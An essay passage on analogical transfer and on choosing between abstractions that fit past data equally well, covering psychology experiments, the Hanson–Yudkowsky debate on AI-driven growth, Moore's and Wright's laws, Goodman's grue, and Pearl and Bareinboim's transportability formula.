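Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, looked for ways to get people to extract the general pattern from what they read. When students read one story, it helped little to have them summarise it, or to add a statement of the principle or a diagram. When students read two stories and described how they were alike, they often wrote down the shared pattern without being asked, and the better their description, the more likely they were to solve the tumour problem. Adding the statement or the diagram to two stories also helped a good deal.

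That last result has some independent support. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, in which Boyce and colleagues (2023) also found that a statement of the principle clearly improved transfer from a pair of stories.

Comparing examples seems to help people transfer what they learn. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found more transfer when people had to compare two stories than when they only read both. The benefit extends beyond puzzles to teaching negotiation, where Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found that novices learned much more from comparing two cases than from studying them separately. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison during learning the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer.

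Hanson's advice to vet an abstraction on several well-known cases may therefore also make the abstraction easier to recall, a benefit he did not claim. Someone who has checked an abstraction against farming and industry has also compared the two, and so is probably more likely to think of it when it applies to something else. Being easier to recall would not make the abstraction any truer of the new case.

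### Why the wrong cases come to mind

People often recall the wrong old case, whereas the students who missed the general's story may have recalled none. The psychologist Brian Ross taught students six principles of probability, each through a different story, such as one about a drunk and his keys. Students found a later problem with a similar story line easier if it needed the same principle and harder if it needed a different one.

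Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, measured which old cases people recall. Students read 32 short stories. In one, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again.

About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any old one that came to mind. Some of the new stories looked like the old ones but worked differently. In one, an eagle gives a sportsman her feathers in return for a promise not to attack eagles, and he later shoots her with a bolt fitted with them. Other stories looked different but worked in the same way. In one of these, a neighbour fires badly aimed missiles at a small country that makes the world's smartest computers. The country offers to sell the neighbour some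 computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again.

Students recalled the old story after 78% of the lookalikes and 44% of the analogies. In a second experiment the figures were 53% and 12%, and in a third 52% and 7%. The rate for analogies varied a good deal with the participants and the set of stories, but the rate for lookalikes was much higher every time. In the third experiment, participants also recalled the old story after 17% of the stories that shared only its characters or objects, not its events or plot.

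Students mostly recalled the lookalikes from memory, but they favored the analogies when they saw both stories side by side. They rated how well one could predict the second story from the first at about 4.2 out of 5 for the analogies and 2.7 for the lookalikes. They also judged the analogies to be more similar overall.

Gentner and colleagues tested whether students had simply forgotten the plots by asking other students, a week after they read a story, which of two new stories better matched it. When both options had characters similar to the original's but only one had the same plot, students picked that one 82% of the time, so they had remembered the plot. When neither option shared its characters with the original, they did little better than chance, presumably because nothing in the new stories reminded them of the old one.

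Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh found a weaker bias toward surface similarity. In their variation on the tumour problem, surface and structural similarity had about equal influence on whether people thought of the old story, and only structural similarity affected whether they could apply it. Gentner and colleagues replied that people solving a problem may reject useless memories before mentioning them, which would hide some of the effect of surface similarity.

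Gentner and colleagues also built a computer model of how such a memory could work. It first makes a list for each story of how often each term occurs in it. To compare a new story with an old one, the program multiplies the two counts for every term and adds up the results:

score = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

Here u₁ and v₁ are the number of times the first term occurs in the new story and the old one, respectively. This calculation is quick enough to search a large memory, but it ignores who did what to whom. "The hawk feared the hunter" and "the hunter feared the hawk" produce identical lists. The program then takes the best match, and any other within 10% of it, and compares their relations with those in the new story in detail. In a test with 36 stories in memory, it retrieved the different types of match in the same order of frequency as people did. This is modest support, since the researchers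 translated the stories into the program's notation themselves and used only nine sets of them. But there is separate evidence that people compare in two stages. When people tried to recognise sentences they had read earlier, they could quickly reject one made of new words, but they needed about 700 milliseconds to reject one that only swapped who attracted whom.

A memory like this usually serves people well, because things that look alike tend to work alike. Something that looks like a tiger probably is one. Gentner and colleagues call this the kind world hypothesis. Such a memory suits what the first section called a new case of a known type, but it is least reliable for a new arrangement, where familiar parts may work together in an unfamiliar way. The results support part of Yudkowsky's complaint about surface resemblances, which do come to mind easily. The experiments also suggest an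 easy remedy, which is for people to put the two cases side by side and ask what one case would help them predict about the other.

### Scientists at work

Results from students who read stories for course credit may not apply to experts. Gentner and colleagues cite a study by Laura Novick, who found that expert mathematicians were more likely than novices to recall an earlier problem with the same structure. The experts also recalled problems that were only superficially similar, but they rejected these faster than novices did. One explanation is that experts describe every problem in their field with the same few theoretical terms, so problems with the same structure come to look similar to them.

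*How Scientists Really Reason* (1995) describes the year psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent recording meetings at leading molecular biology laboratories to see how scientists reason when nobody has set them a puzzle. The scientists often used several analogies in an hour, without being given a hint. When an experiment went wrong, they compared it with others on the same or a similar organism. To work out what a gene did, they compared it with well-understood genes in other organisms. They very rarely made comparisons with anything outside biology.

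Dunbar concluded that the laboratory tasks made analogy look harder than it is. In the usual experiment, the psychologist chooses the old case and tests whether people think of it, while in ordinary life people can use anything they know. When he and Isabelle Blanchette asked people to make up their own analogies for cutting a government deficit, most of their analogies had nothing to do with government finances.

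Dunbar's observations are good evidence against the view that people rarely reason by analogy, but weaker evidence against Gick and Holyoak, because an observer at a meeting can't hear the analogies that scientists miss. Most of the analogies Dunbar heard were also between similar things, such as two related genes. Related genes tend to look alike and work alike, so a biologist can find the right one by recalling genes that look similar.

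Another objection to the tumour experiments is that people in them learn a solution before they meet the problem, whereas someone with a real problem may have it for weeks before finding something useful. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people problems, let them get stuck, and then showed them related material without mentioning the connection. People used the material unprompted and solved more of the problems. Gick and Holyoak had earlier let students work on the tumour problem before reading the story about the general, but found no benefit. Without a hint, 35% of these students then solved it, compared with 41% of those who read the story first. Whether having an unsolved problem in mind helps people notice a useful case probably depends on the problem and the material.

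### Models made for the occasion

All this work assumes that people deal with a new situation by matching it to one old case, but they may also combine many pieces of knowledge into something new. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) proposed that people facing an unfamiliar question build a small causal model for that question alone. They gave people short descriptions of invented sports contests and asked them to judge, for instance, how strong an athlete was or who would win. Each contest involved several causes, and some descriptions included an odd detail that no researcher could have listed in advance.

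The researchers then built a program to do the same. It used a language model to suggest which considerations mattered and write them as a small set of probabilistic rules, and a second component to calculate what followed from the rules. The program's answers were closer to people's than those of the language model alone.

This does not prove that people think this way, since two processes can give similar answers. It also doesn't explain the hardest step, finding the relevant considerations. The program does this with a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody knows how people do it. But the proposal fits Yudkowsky's idea of a causal model that combines familiar parts in a new way. It fits Hanson's descriptive claim equally well, because every part of the model comes from what people already know about strength, effort and luck.

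Games offer a cleaner test, because researchers can invent ones that nobody has played. In *People Use Fast, Flat Goal-Directed Simulation to Reason about Novel Problems*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave more than a thousand people a selection from 121 two-player board games, almost all of them new to the participants. Some people judged how fair or how much fun a game would be before playing it. Others played it for the first time or watched somebody else play.

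The researchers could predict people's judgments well with a model that imagines a few rounds of play, looks only a short way ahead, and prefers moves that bring a player closer to winning or stop the opponent. A model of expert play, which searches much further ahead, predicted them less well. So people could judge a new game by imagining how play would unfold under its rules, without having to remember a game that closely resembled it. They still relied on some general ideas from other games, such as taking turns and blocking an opponent.

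In those experiments people knew the rules. Players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, are not given them. A player sees a simple coloured display, tries the available actions, and has to discover what they do and what counts as winning. The foundation tested the puzzles on people and reported that humans could solve all of them.

That perfect score means that people solved every puzzle, but not necessarily that each person did. The ARC Prize Foundation also used the human tests to set the difficulty, so the score partly reflects how the puzzles were chosen. It is still strong evidence that people can learn to act well in a small world that nobody has explained to them. The best AI systems scored under 1% when the puzzles came out, but *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported 62.7% for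 that model in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in one with context-management features designed by OpenAI.

The human players still relied on old knowledge. The designers left out language and specialised facts, but they built the puzzles around what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic sense of objects, number, space and purpose. Much of it resembles what Carey attributes to infants. A player who presses a key and sees a square move will probably assume that she controls the square, that walls will stop it, and that she should move it somewhere. Many adults have also played video games and know that a shrinking bar usually means they are running out of something.

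The puzzles therefore show that very general knowledge helps people a lot in a new arrangement. They can't show how people would manage with a new kind of thing, because the designers built every puzzle from concepts that they and the players already had. The players could also test a wrong guess with their next key press. Someone trying to foresee what a thing will do before it exists can't test guesses this way, and may hold on much longer to the first comparison that comes to mind.

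## How can one choose between abstractions that fit the past equally well?

People can test an abstraction on things that already exist, even when they can't yet test a guess based on it about something that doesn't. This was the point of Hanson's advice to vet abstractions. On 3 December 2008, two weeks after the exchange about the hammer, he added that people shouldn't try out new abstractions on a subject they know little about.

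Companies often asked Robin Hanson whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but that anyone who doubted these markets should test them on topics where many similar forecasts can be made in a short time and compared with those of rival methods. Similarly, an astronomer who explains the vast voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter should ask where someone could find or make some of it nearby.

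*Vet Abstractions* lists several ways to test an abstraction. One can collect examples and check which of the abstraction's claims hold for them, or look for patterns in the examples and see which abstractions fit. If an abstraction implies a symmetry, one can look for it in the examples. One can also apply an abstraction and a broader version of it to the same case, or compare the conclusions of related abstractions. Hanson added that there is no general answer and that each academic field has its own tests. A reader replied that academic approval is a poor test by itself, because respected scholars ran medicine before the twentieth century and got most of it wrong.

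Vetting an abstraction works well when there are many past cases to test it on. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested a general version of Moore's law, which says that the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. It used historical data on 53 technologies and a method called hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data from before some past date and comparing it with what happened next. After rescaling, the errors for many technologies and forecast lengths followed the same distribution. Someone who uses the law to forecast the price of solar panels therefore also knows roughly how wrong the forecast could be. There have been too few industrial revolutions to test abstractions about them in this way.

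### What a good record leaves open

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the next day, objecting that "verified" is a slippery word because several abstractions can fit the same past data but predict different futures. He called this problem underconstraint, and thought it was small for highly regular things like atoms but worse for things that result from many interacting parts, such as an economy.

Moore's law and Wright's law can fit the same past costs equally well. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) defines Wright's law as relating cost to the total number of units ever made, instead of to time. Each doubling of that total cuts the cost by the same percentage, supposedly because firms learn from practice. If the total doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every two years, and an analyst could attribute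 the fall to either time or practice.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from both laws. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, and Wright's law did only slightly better overall. But the choice between the laws matters to a government that wants to make solar panels cheaper by buying many of them. The purchases will lower the price if Wright's law describes the cause, but if only time matters, the government could wait and get the same price.

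Yudkowsky took his own example from economics. Some growth theorists supposed that people make new ideas by combining old ones. If there are N ideas and people combine them three at a time, the number of possible combinations is

N! / (3! (N − 3)!)

Choosing three ideas from 100 gives 161,700 possible combinations. The theorists concluded that there will always be more ideas than people can explore, so progress depends on the number of people exploring them. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rest of the theory used only this conclusion. Growth data could therefore support the claim that there are more ideas than people can explore, but not the claim that ideas come from combining other ideas. He expected anyone who tried to build an AI on the second claim to quickly discover that it explained little.

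An abstraction can also be right about the past and still leave open how to apply it to the future. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and used the trend in computer speed to work out when machines would match it. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec said much less about whether an AI would need as much computing power as a brain, or whether the first supercomputer that powerful was the right milestone for predicting AI. His calculations implied AI by about 2008. By then supercomputers were even more powerful than he had expected, but no such AI existed.

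### How fast is the next growth mode?

Hanson's growth modes show how much can depend on the choice of abstraction. In an article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging and every 900 years once they farmed. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has doubled about every 15 years. Growth was therefore about 280 times as fast under farming as under foraging, which Hanson rounded to 250, and 60 times as fast under industry as under farming.

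If the next growth mode is also 60 to 250 times faster than the one before it, the world economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to between 22 and 91 days, or about three weeks to three months. Hanson's article, however, gave a range of a week to a month.

The article doesn't explain the difference, but the paper behind it, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), contains a likely reason. In the model Hanson preferred, the change from farming to industry is still going on, and the economy is slowly approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives 9 and 38 days, close to his published range. If he did this, he mixed two models, because the factor of 60 comes from the 15-year figure. Using 6.3 years throughout makes industry about 144 times as fast as farming and narrows the forecast to between 9 and 16 days.

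The paper also shows how little the past data did to decide between the two models. Hanson had 54 estimates of world output, going back two million years. One of his models simply adds four exponential curves. The other uses three curves and combines each one, x, with the next, y, by the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. If a is very large, the economy switches at once to whichever mode is bigger, and if a is close to zero, the change is very slow. In Hanson's best fit, a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry, so farming replaced foraging quite sharply while industry blended with farming. The two models have the same number of adjustable values.

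| | Four added curves | Three curves with adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Doubling time, foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time, unnamed mode | 58 years | none |
| Doubling time, industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Possible next doubling times | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

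The models' average errors differ by a tenth of a percentage point, but one allows a next doubling time of four years and the other allows at most about two weeks. Hanson preferred the model with adjustable transitions. He had trouble saying what the 58-year mode in the other model was, which is a fair complaint, but about the model's meaning rather than its fit. His published forecasts also changed. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a short announcement of the work from June 1998, put the next doubling time between one month and four years.

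Other people have fitted a different shape to the long record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that more people develop more technology, and better technology supports more people. In the resulting pattern, called hyperbolic growth, each doubling of the population takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. According to Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), von Foerster's equation matched population almost perfectly from the Stone Age to his own day. It also implied that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth started to slow within about a decade of 1960.

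Hanson fitted a hyperbola to his output data. Its average error was 10%, much worse than that of his own models, and it predicted infinite output in 2004. But *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates by Brad DeLong, the economic historian whose figures Hanson also used, to list how long each doubling of output took from the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100 and 40. By 1975 a doubling took 15 years. The list shows steady acceleration and no obvious growth modes. Doublings since then have taken 20 years or more, so the hyperbola fits recent decades poorly. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warns against making too much of this slowdown, since earlier ones ended with bursts of innovation.

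To compare curves statistically, one has to say what the errors should look like, as one participant explained in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Otherwise, output can be described as any curve plus an error. The curve could be the Manhattan skyline, and the error would make up the difference, so "every model then fits". If one assumes, for example, that this year's error doesn't help predict next year's, a curve that levels off in 1950 fails, because real output is above it every year afterwards.

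The participant had built such a model for hyperbolic growth and fitted it to output from 10,000 BC to 1700. It gave only about a 10% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820, so growth may well come in bursts, as Hanson thought. Even if it does, the two views of the future would not differ much. If the next mode doubles the economy every week or two, and the mode after it is a hundred times faster, output will then double every few hours.

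In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes a check on his own account. He says it requires the forager era to be a single mode, in which people's capacity grew fairly smoothly apart from rare disasters. This is a good test because a rival account could easily imply otherwise, but he admits that the data on foragers are poor.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) looked for a cause that would explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years. For most of history, extra output supported extra people, who produced more and had more ideas. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra workers. On this account, which curve applies depends on whether an economy can turn its output into more labour. If machines could do the work of people, extra output could again add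 labour. Davidson asks the kind of causal question Yudkowsky wanted to ask, and answers it with growth theory, the field Hanson trusted. Other causal accounts could fit the same record, but this one at least identifies what would have to change for growth to speed up.

### Whose eighteen months?

Yudkowsky's clearest example of underconstraint is Moore's law, in the form that says chip speed doubles every 18 months. The law could be about calendar time, or it could be about thinking, so that speed doubles whenever chip researchers have put in another 18 months of thought. Both versions fit all the data because human researchers have always thought at about the same speed.

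He then imagined that the researchers were software running on the latest chips. If the law is about calendar time, each doubling still takes 18 months. If it is about thinking time, the first doubling takes 18 months, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months of calendar time and the third takes four and a half.

| Chip speed | Months elapsed, calendar version | Months elapsed, thinking version |
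|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 | 18 |
| 4 times | 36 | 27 |
| 8 times | 54 | 31.5 |
| 16 times | 72 | 33.75 |

The figures for the thinking version never get past 36 months, however many doublings one adds. Yudkowsky also wrote this as an equation. Let y be the amount of thinking the researchers have done and t the calendar time. Chip speed grows exponentially with thinking, so it is eʸ in suitable units. The researchers run on the chips, so their thinking builds up at that same speed:

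dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

Here C is a constant, and y becomes infinite when t reaches C. The equation reaches infinity sooner than the table, after about 26 months, because it assumes the researchers speed up continuously rather than only at the end of each doubling.

Yudkowsky did not believe that chips could become infinitely fast, because physics sets limits. He also allowed that a delay that would have lasted ten years in our world would last ten years of the software researchers' own time, though much less calendar time would pass. He called the scenario unrealistic, partly because somebody would be bound to try making the software researchers more intelligent, not just faster.

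He admitted that the data could not choose between the versions, but he found it absurd that chips would have improved on the same calendar schedule if the researchers had been thinking many times faster. That seems right, though it rules out only the version in which progress depends purely on the calendar. He had also mentioned a version in which chips improve because companies invest exponentially more in factories and research, with diminishing returns. In that case, faster thinkers would help only as far as factories and funding kept up. A reader had also pointed out in November that computers were already doing more of the design work in each generation, yet the doubling time had not become shorter, perhaps because the problems were getting harder just as fast.

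Yudkowsky replied by asking what would happen if one thing changed. Suppose Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could not study them. He guessed that the doubling time might drop from 18 months to 17, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. But if the engineers were software and moved to chips six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times faster. Although his answers were guesses, questions like these are more useful than further checks of the old curve, because the rival versions predict different outcomes.

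Hanson complained that the model left out things that even the simplest growth models include. He also thought it was too easy to build models in which something grows explosively. A company can always find assumptions under which its profits shoot up, but very few million-dollar investments return billions.

### Grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that past evidence underconstrains even predictions that nobody doubts. Suppose a thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Someone who expects all emeralds to be green and someone who expects them all to be grue have the same evidence, but the first predicts that an emerald dug up in 2101 will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

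Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed for having a date in its definition, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean the reverse, blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" when the two conflict, because it is better entrenched. People have used it in many predictions and have never used "grue" in one. This resembles Hanson's preference for abstractions that researchers have used for decades. Goodman also left room for new terms, which can gain standing from their connection to old ones.

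Hanson's tests alone could not produce this result, because "grue" has passed every test that "green" has passed. Entrenchment also gives a doubtful answer about the chips. Engineers have always plotted their progress against calendar years, and hardly anyone has plotted it against researchers' thinking time. So Goodman's rule seems to favour the calendar version, which is hard to believe once the researchers think a thousand times faster. We doubt it because we know that chips improve through engineers' work, not through the mere passage of time. A defender of Goodman can reasonably reply that this knowledge is entrenched too, with a much longer record than Moore's law. But then one can't judge an abstraction by its own record alone, and must also ask how it fits with everything else people know about the causes.

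Forecasters who use base rates face a related difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. A sixty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of sixty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. A forecaster's estimate of his chance of living to eighty depends on which class she uses. If she narrows the class to people who share more of his traits, she soon has too few people to base an estimate on.

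The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that this problem arises in some form under all the main definitions of probability, including the one based on frequency. He suggested treating every probability as relative to some condition. The man then has one chance of reaching eighty given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and there is no further fact about his chance independent of such conditions. This removes the contradiction, but an insurer still has to decide what to charge him.

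The next growth mode also belongs to several classes. Hanson compared it with the arrivals of farming and industry, both of which raised the growth rate enormously, but one could also compare it with major inventions in general. *Robin Hanson* (Finney, 2004), a mailing-list message, reprints an essay in which Hanson says that writing, printing, electricity and hundreds of other innovations did not raise the growth rate. Finney noticed that Hanson had drawn the opposite lesson in other work, arguing that no single technology was likely to bring very fast growth soon because the world economy absorbs even one as broad as the computer so slowly.

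Hanson's essay contains a partial answer. About 70% of the world's income pays for human labour, so machines that could do almost everything people do would affect the economy far more than a new source of energy would. Hanson needed this causal argument, which may well be right, to explain why the next change might belong with farming and industry rather than with the printing press.

### One standard for both sides

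Yudkowsky said that new abstractions were necessary because a self-improving AI was so unlike anything in the existing literature. Hanson replied that needing an abstraction is no reason to trust it. He also thought Yudkowsky was objecting to the wrong standard, since "verify" is a much higher standard than "vet".

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection did not run into diminishing returns as brains grew, citing as evidence that human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. Hanson reasonably objected that this was nowhere near enough to show it. When he asked whether any biologist had found the same, Yudkowsky did not know of one.

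But Yudkowsky wanted Hanson to meet the same standard. He asked Hanson to suppose that by 1970 computers could run researchers as capable as humans, and to say which well-tested abstraction would predict the later course of Moore's law. Hanson pointed to a paper of his own, which he called an early and crude attempt, that used one of the simplest standard models of growth. Yudkowsky found that the paper's machine workers became cheaper over time but never thought faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions one could add to a standard model before it stopped counting as tested, and whether a model of faster researchers with no more additions than Hanson's would be just as good.

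Hanson never gave a number or a rule. He said that economists' simplest models use a single quantity for labour, which covers the number of workers, their hours and how fast they think. But he accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in research.

That single quantity is itself underconstrained. As Yudkowsky pointed out, nine women can't produce a baby in one month. Similarly, a hundred times as many researchers will not do in one year what the original group would do in a hundred. But people have thought at about the same speed in every economy on record. Economists may have tested the standard model for decades, but they have never been able to test whether more workers and faster workers have the same effect. Applying the model to machines that think faster depends on the answer.

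### Does a deep theory have to predict something new?

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, this time about expected utility theory. In this theory, an agent takes each option, multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Yudkowsky thought that any mind good enough at solving new problems would act roughly like this. In the transcript, they spend almost an hour on Ngo's request for examples of successful predictions made with the theory.

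Yudkowsky said such examples were rare, because people already know most of what a deep theory predicts. He pointed to evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans will enjoy sex. Without the theory, it would be a mystery why animals don't get their greatest pleasure from rolling down hills, though a sceptic can dismiss the prediction as common sense. Expected utility theory likewise implies that people want some things more than others and take likelihoods into account when they act.

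Ngo replied that supporters of any theory can make claims like that. He accepted that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour, but people have often greatly overrated how much existing data supported an elegant theory. New predictions are the best protection against this mistake. He also expected a truly deep theory to be useful in areas nobody had thought of, as probability theory was.

Yudkowsky answered that the world offers only two major examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings. He said that people who claim to be too modest to reason carefully about those two are relying on some other theory without admitting it. He compared himself to a man lost in a forest, who should still work out which way is probably north but shouldn't be as confident as someone with a map. Ngo thought having only two examples made the lack of predictions more worrying.

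Ngo seems to have the stronger argument about how to choose between theories. Almost any account of human behaviour implies that people want some things more than others, so that fact can't favour one account over another. A new prediction helps because nobody could have adjusted the theory to fit the result, and it helps most if a rival theory predicts something else. But Yudkowsky was right that people sometimes have to act before such a test is possible. For example, the calendar and thinking versions of Moore's law will make the same predictions until researchers start to think faster.

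Sometimes a familiar case can separate the rivals earlier. A reader of the conversation proposed such a case for expected utility theory. Bacteria can make many of the substances they need in several ways, and can often turn one substance into another and back. If they use their resources efficiently, one should be able to give each substance a value so that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more value into less. The reader knew of no experiment that had checked this, so it was a real prediction. Ngo welcomed it and asked for more.

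Yudkowsky later objected that Ngo was judging the theory by the wrong standard. He argued that people tested Newton's work by checking whether the planets moved as his equations predicted, without first requiring him to show that calculus was a powerful piece of mathematics. Similarly, he thought people should ask how closely a particular mind matches the theory. But Ngo had doubts about how close that match would be, and it is harder to check than the motion of the planets, which astronomers could observe.

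## When does knowledge of old cases hold in a new one?

When astronomers find a new planet, they can use Newton's equations to predict its motion because they have good reason to think gravity acts on it as it does on other planets. In a case like this, it is easy to accept Hanson's claim that we can learn about a thing from the past even if it differs from everything before it. The claim is harder to apply when nobody is sure what has stayed the same.

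In a comment reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's condition for predicting something unprecedented was that it consist of "sufficiently similar parts put together in a new structure". For example, before life began, stars had given rise to planets, and planets to tidal pools. The first replicator turned this chain into a loop because it gave rise to more of itself. The chemistry of each step was familiar, and only the loop was new. But Yudkowsky did not say how similar the parts have to be, or how anyone could check. Researchers in statistics and computer science have found more exact answers for narrower problems.

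### Taking a result to another city

Suppose a treatment works well in a trial in one city, and doctors in another city want to know how well it would work there. In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014) study when researchers can answer this question from the trial. They call a result transportable if researchers can work it out for the second city from the trial and from what they can observe there, without running another experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually list what could go wrong with such a transfer but rarely state the assumptions that would justify it.

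They make their assumptions explicit by drawing a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. For the trial, one might draw arrows from treatment to recovery, from age to recovery, and from age to treatment, since older people seek treatment more often. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Having no arrow from eye colour to recovery means that a different eye colour would not affect recovery if the other causes stayed the same.

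The notation distinguishes between watching people take a treatment and giving it to them. P(y|x) is the probability of recovery, y, among people who chose the treatment, x. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of recovery if doctors gave everyone the treatment. If mostly old people choose it, and old people recover less often with or without it, P(y|x) will make the treatment look worse than it is. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so age can't affect the choice and researchers can estimate P(y|do(x)).

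Pearl and Bareinboim then mark every variable whose causes may work differently in the two places. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the result in New York, where people are older on average. They put a marker on age but none on recovery, so they are assuming that a sixty-year-old in New York would respond to the treatment just as a sixty-year-old in Los Angeles did. The prediction for New York is then

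P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The asterisk marks quantities for New York, z stands for an age group, and Σ means adding up the results for all age groups. The formula multiplies each group's recovery rate in the Los Angeles trial by that group's share of New York's population. The shares could come from a census, so nobody in New York has to try the treatment first.

The same formula works for any division of patients into types. Suppose a treatment succeeds in 80% of type A patients and 40% of type B patients. In a population with 70% type A and 30% type B, the overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68%. In a population with 20% type A and 80% type B, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 48%. Doctors who expected the first population's rate in the second would overestimate it by 20 percentage points.

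People can predict a 48% success rate without having seen one before. The population is a new mixture of familiar types, so it meets Yudkowsky's condition. It also fits Hanson's account, because "type A" is an abstraction.

Some differences between two places don't matter. If the only difference were that New Yorkers were keener to seek treatment, the result from Los Angeles would still hold, since the trial had already removed the effect of people's own choices. For other differences, researchers can't tell from the data whether they matter. Suppose neither city recorded age, but both recorded how well people spoke the language, which goes with age but has no effect on recovery, and these language skills differed between the cities. If New Yorkers learn the language younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the overall result from Los Angeles applies unchanged. If the difference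 comes from age, the researchers may have to adjust the result. The recorded figures could be the same in both cases, so this is a case of underconstraint, and more figures of the same kind would not help.

The formula also changes if the treatment affects the variable that researchers use to divide people into groups. For example, a drug may prevent heart disease by lowering cholesterol. Once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, companies rush to sell other products that lower it, and the population then differs from the one in the trial. Researchers may have to weight the trial's results by the cholesterol levels of people who take the drug in the new population, P*(z|x), rather than by the levels in the whole population. Even this is right only under further assumptions, such as that the change comes from how people respond to the drug and not from a hidden cause.

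Bareinboim (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, addresses how to decide, for any diagram of this type, whether two populations share enough to permit a transfer. The diagram has to come from elsewhere, and Pearl and Bareinboim assume that researchers already know, at least roughly, where the populations may differ. If researchers know so little that they have to mark every variable as possibly different, nothing carries over, and they must study the new population from scratch.

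One can restate Yudkowsky's case about AI as a claim about which mechanism differs between the old cases and the new one. In a June 2008 post, he argued that inventions have built on earlier inventions throughout history, while the brains that produced them stayed much the same. Writing and science helped people think, but the first person to discover a theorem about good reasoning could not rewrite his own brain to follow it. An AI that could redesign itself would change the mechanism behind all the inventions. Hanson's growth rates come from economies in which that mechanism hardly changed, so they hold for the new case only if changing it makes little difference to growth. Hanson thought economists had the tools to deal with this, since they already study which innovations raise growth rates.

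### A type nobody has treated

Now suppose the new population also includes type C patients, but the trial had none. The formula requires a success rate for type C, which is unknown. If the population is 20% type A, 30% type B and 50% type C, types A and B contribute 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 28 percentage points, to the overall success rate. Type C could add between 0 and 50 points.

| Population | Type A | Type B | Type C | Overall success |
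|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the trial | 70% | 30% | none | 68% |
| New mixture | 20% | 80% | none | 48% |
| A few of type C | 20% | 75% | 5% | 46% to 51% |
| Half of type C | 20% | 30% | 50% | 28% to 78% |

A larger trial with the same two types would not narrow these ranges. But an unfamiliar element adds little uncertainty to the prediction if it makes up a small enough part of the whole. A doctor who only needs to know whether the treatment works more than 40% of the time can use the prediction for the third population, even though she knows nothing about type C.

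Researchers may be able to narrow the range by looking at how the treatment works. If it blocks an enzyme, and laboratory tests show that type C patients have the same enzyme as type A, it is reasonable to expect similar results. Type C is then a new arrangement of familiar parts, and the researchers are assuming that the enzymes are alike rather than the whole patients. Yudkowsky wanted to make the same kind of move when he went from living things to atoms. This only works if the new case can be described at a lower level that is already familiar.

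All this assumes that the doctors know type C exists. If they don't, they will count these patients as type A or type B and confidently report a single figure.

### An error bound with a term nobody can check

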